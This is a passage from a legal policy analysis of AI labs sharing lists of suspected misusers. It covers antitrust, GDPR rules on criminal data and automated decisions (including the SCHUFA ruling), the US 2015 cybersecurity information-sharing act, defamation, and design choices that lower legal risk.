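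Some doubt that the labs need a new law. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing options allow more joint safety work than the debate suggests. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether existing law leaves room for competitors to cooperate on AI safety, or whether the agencies need to give clearer guidance.

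Sharing threat information is easier to defend than slowing development, because it doesn't require any lab to offer less to its legitimate customers. The labs should keep the two apart, because if executives discuss attackers and release dates in one meeting, they will find it harder to convince a court that the meeting was only about attackers.

### Personal data under EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people. That includes a student's email address and often a network address, but not a company's billing identifier unless it identifies a person. A lab outside the EU must also comply when it offers its service to people there.

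Under the GDPR, a lab needs a legal basis for sharing personal data. The most likely one is "legitimate interests", which applies only if the lab or another party has a genuine interest, the sharing is necessary for that interest, and the person's own interests don't outweigh it. The GDPR's preamble mentions fraud prevention and network security as legitimate interests, so entries about fraud and hacking are easier to justify. A vague entry such as "suspicious user" is harder to justify because it doesn't show what the sharing is necessary for.

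Even with a legal basis, a private organisation may process data about criminal convictions and offences only if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards (GDPR, Article 10). It is less clear whether Article 10 covers a company's unproven suspicions, and national laws differ. British law, which still follows the GDPR closely, expressly includes alleged offences. It also has a provision for members of anti-fraud organisations, which helps schemes like Cifas. In the Netherlands, companies that share a blacklist of suspected offenders may need a licence from the data protection authority.

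Labs can't avoid Article 10 just by leaving out the word "crime", because an entry such as "ran commands on a network without its owner's permission" still describes an offence. Labs will need to check the law of each EU country whose residents they list, and some countries may not allow the list without a licence or new legislation.

The GDPR also obliges organisations to inform people:

- The contributor must tell its users about the purposes for which it uses their data and the recipients, or the kinds of recipients. A privacy notice can do this in general terms before any misuse occurs.
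- A recipient that gets someone's data from another lab must normally inform that person within a month at the latest, and say where the data came from. It may hold back if informing the person would seriously impair the purpose of the processing.
- A person who asks for their data can normally also learn which organisations received it. In a 2023 case against the Austrian postal service, the EU Court of Justice ruled that they are entitled to the actual names, with limited exceptions.
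- A lab that corrects or erases data must tell every recipient, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

The last duty adds a legal reason to the practical ones given earlier for recording who received each entry. The second duty could require five recipients to write to the same person. One properly written notice from the contributor, naming all the recipients, should be enough, because recipients don't have to tell the person what that person already knows.

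### The SCHUFA ruling on automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

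SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A bank refused a loan to an applicant after receiving information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but the agency gave only a general description, citing trade secrets. SCHUFA argued that it had made no decision, because the bank had refused the loan.

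In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the organisation that receives it "draws strongly" on it to enter, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the credit agency SCHUFA gave the applicant a poor score. The Court of Justice was also concerned that, if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not get an explanation from the bank, which did not know how the score worked, or from SCHUFA, which did.

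A shared list could create the same gap, because the recipient bans the user but the contributor has the evidence. But software produced SCHUFA's score, while people might approve an entry on the list, so whether Article 22 applies depends on what both labs do. The table shows how it would probably apply to an individual whose account a lab closes.

| Who produces the entry | What the recipient does | Is Article 22 likely to apply? |
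|---|---|---|
| A classifier | Software closes the account on a match | Yes, to the closure and probably also to the entry |
| A classifier | A person nearly always closes the account because of the entry | Yes, to the entry, as with SCHUFA's score |
| Two reviewers | Software closes the account on a match | Probably, to the closure, because nobody has judged whether the match is right |
| Two reviewers | An investigator decides on the recipient's own evidence | No |

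The third row is the most doubtful. The contributor's reviewers decided only that somebody had attacked a network. They never considered whether a student at another lab who uses the same proxy is that person. This weakens any argument by the contributor that its reviewers supplied the human judgment.

A lab can measure how strongly it relies on entries by tracking the share of matched accounts its investigators close. If they close 98%, a regulator will suspect that they merely approve the matches. A lower figure doesn't prove that the reviews are good, but it shows that the result isn't automatic. The planted entries described earlier would be better evidence, since an investigator who examines a harmless account should leave it open.

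The Court of Justice ruled on credit scores again in February 2025, in a case involving the Austrian arm of Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-reporting company. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce the credit score. If the credit-reporting company claims the details are trade secrets, it must give them to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. The reviewer proposed earlier, who tests secret evidence on a listed customer's behalf, would do something similar.

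In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that an automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. Labs would have more freedom to automate, but they would still have to show that the decision was necessary for their contract with the person, and let that person contest it. A scheme that leaves bans to investigators would comply with either version.

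### The US cybersecurity sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies in the United States some legal protection when they share threat information. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, they may exchange "cyber threat indicators" for cybersecurity purposes even if other laws would otherwise forbid it, and doing so does not violate antitrust law. The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* bars lawsuits over sharing or receiving indicators in accordance with the Act, and it creates no duty to act on them.

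According to the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption*, the Act does not permit boycotts or exchanges of customer lists. Labs may tell each other about an attacker's server, but the Act won't protect an agreement to ban everyone on the list. A file of banned customers without threat details could look like a customer list. The ban on lawsuits covers sharing and receiving threat indicators but does not mention closing an account, so a customer who loses service because of a false entry could still sue the recipient over the closure.

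Not all misuse of an AI model counts as a cybersecurity threat. In the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), a threat is an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of such a system or its data. An action that only breaks a consumer service's terms does not count. The Act's coverage of the labs' main concerns is therefore uneven:

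| Misuse | Probably covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Using a model to break into a hospital's network | Yes | The user attacks an information system |
| Using a customer's stolen access key | Yes | The thief gains unauthorised use of the lab's own system |
| Getting past a model's safeguards to obtain weapons advice | Unclear | The user defeats a safeguard, but it protects the public more than the system |
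| Copying a model through fraudulent accounts | Unclear | The labs could argue that copying harms confidentiality, but breaking consumer terms is not enough |
| Running fake dating profiles | Probably not | The operator deceives people without attacking a system |

Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information, thinks the Act's existing definitions could arguably cover much of what AI needs. But he told Roll Call that the Act would "absolutely" benefit from definitions related to distillation attacks (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). Until Congress adds them, labs should record for each entry whether they rely on the Act. They will often need another legal basis for entries about biological weapons or fraud.

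Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove any information that it *knows* to be personal and that is not directly related to a threat. It can do this by reviewing the indicator or using software. If the stolen key had belonged to an innocent sole trader, the rule would probably not have kept the trader's billing identifier off the list, because the attack ran through that account and so the identifier was directly related to the threat. The rule would require Lab A to remove the email addresses of strangers in a customer's conversations if it knew that the addresses identified people and they had no direct connection with the attack.

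The Act also requires recipients to follow lawful restrictions that the contributor places on an indicator. Labs could use this to give their own rules legal force. For example, a contributor could set an expiry date for an indicator and forbid recipients from banning a user because of that indicator alone.

The Act first expired on 30 September 2025, which removed protections against lawsuits, antitrust claims, public-records requests and use by regulators, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Congress has since renewed it for short periods. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* describes a renewal signed on 3 February 2026 that applied retroactively from the original expiry and ran to the end of September. The Act was in force on 5 December 2026 under a stopgap that ends on 11 December, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law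 through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want an extension to 2035, but Senator Rand Paul has blocked a long renewal, demanding a provision on free speech.

If the Act lapses again, it will still protect sharing done while it was in force. Congress has retroactively protected sharing during a lapse before, but labs can't rely on it to do so again. Daniel said he had not seen much change in how companies share, but that the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. The labs should decide now which entries they would continue to share without the Act. Technical indicators, such as the hash of a malicious file, would be the easiest to defend.

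### Defamation and contract

A lab that falsely tells other labs that a customer is a criminal may have defamed that customer. An American case shows that one mistaken report to a few recipients can be enough. In July 1976, Dun & Bradstreet told five subscribers that Greenmoss Builders, a contractor in Vermont, had filed for bankruptcy. A 17-year-old the agency paid to review court filings had confused the firm with one of its former employees. Greenmoss heard about the report from its bank and asked for a correction and the names of the recipients. Dun & Bradstreet sent a correction about a week later but would not name the recipients.

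A jury awarded Greenmoss $50,000 in compensation and $300,000 in punitive damages, and the Supreme Court upheld the award in 1985. The Court treated the report as speech on a private matter, which has less constitutional protection than speech on public issues. An AI lab's list would be similar, since its reports would be confidential and go to a handful of recipients, and the customer may not know who has seen them.

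In many places, labs sued for defamation could rely on "qualified privilege", which often protects people who share information in good faith with others who have a legitimate interest in it. A contributor can lose that privilege if it knows the entry is false, doesn't care whether it is true, or sends it to people with no need for it. In *Silver*, the New York Stock Exchange argued that giving reasons would expose it and its informants to defamation suits. The Supreme Court answered that the privilege reduced this risk, and that the Exchange could also limit the hearing to the parties and necessary witnesses.

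Damages can be hard to win. In the United States, the email marketer e360 Insight sued Spamhaus, a British organisation whose blocklist many email providers use. Spamhaus stopped defending itself, and a judge awarded e360 $11.7 million by default. After further proceedings, an appeals court cut the award to $3 in 2011 because e360 had not properly proved its losses. No court had to decide whether e360 belonged on the list. World-Check settled with the Finsbury Park Mosque, so no court ruled on that entry either.

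Careful wording helps contributors avoid making false statements about a customer. In the stolen-key case, "Requests using this billing identifier attacked a network between 4 and 9 May" was true, but "this customer attacked a network" was false. The first version still carries some risk because readers may infer that the customer was responsible, so the contributor should add that it has not established who sent the requests.

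Contract law matters more to the recipient. A lab's terms usually let it suspend a customer who breaks its rules, but a match only means that another lab suspects the customer. Lab B's right to close the software firm's account without finding a breach will depend on the exact terms and on local law. The labs could rewrite their terms to allow a ban after any match, but a court may refuse to enforce such a term against a consumer. A clause that permits a short restriction while the lab investigates would be easier to justify.

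### Where the laws conflict

A duty to inform the user can conflict with an investigation. The notice rules proposed earlier allow an initial delay of 30 days and extensions to 90. The first 30 days fit within the GDPR's one-month limit for recipients, but that limit is a maximum, and a recipient should not wait that long without a reason. To extend the delay, the labs would need evidence that notice would seriously harm the specific investigation. A general policy of secrecy would not be enough. The contributor has fewer exceptions than the recipients, so it should explain the sharing in its privacy notice from the start.

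Data protection law favours short entries, but a reviewer needs detail to judge a case fairly. Including full logs would also expose other people's conversations to every recipient. Entries can stay short and reviews fair if the contributor keeps the evidence, as proposed earlier, and shows a recipient's reviewer only the parts relevant to a match.

A smaller conflict arises because a wrongly listed person can ask the labs to delete their data, including the minimal record that keeps a withdrawn entry from reappearing. The labs should delete that record too once the entry is no longer at risk of reappearing.

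A joint appeals office can conflict with competition law because the labs agree in advance to follow its decisions. The office should therefore only be able to stop labs from relying on an entry. It should never order a lab to ban someone or forbid it to serve a customer, even after upholding the entry about them. The Digital Services Act similarly lets the platform decide how to act on a trusted flagger's notice.

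### Choices that help under several laws

Four choices reduce the risk under several of these laws at once:

| Choice | Competition law | EU data protection law | 2015 Act | Defamation and contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself | Weakens a claim that labs agreed on a boycott | Avoids purely automated bans | Keeps sharing separate from boycotts | The recipient can point to a breach of its own terms |
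| The list has a narrow purpose | Makes it harder to use against rivals | Makes it easier to show that sharing is necessary | Keeps entries within the definition of a threat | Supports the qualified privilege |
| Entries contain minimal data | Keeps out commercial information | Meets the duty to limit personal data | Helps remove unrelated personal data | Leaves fewer statements that could be false |
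| The user gets a hearing | Helps show a legitimate aim, but does not excuse a boycott | Lets people contest decisions | Not required | Can correct a false entry before the damage grows |

The first choice requires labs to decide independently in practice, not just formally. Each lab should write down its own reasons for a ban and should not tell the others in advance what it will do about an entry. The labs should also avoid publishing a ranking of which labs ban the most matched users, because that could pressure them all to ban.

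Labs should share intelligence only for a closed list of purposes, such as stopping network intrusion, serious fraud and weapons work, with separate legal approval for each. Model copying should have its own list, because sharing intelligence about it carries the greatest competition risk and the 2015 Act may not cover it. Neither list should include spam or unpaid bills.

Before they start, the labs can reduce some of the remaining uncertainty by asking the US Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge their plans. In the EU, the GDPR requires a written assessment before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk, which almost certainly includes sharing a list of suspected criminals. If the assessment finds a high risk that the labs can't reduce, they must consult the data protection authority before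 sharing any entries.
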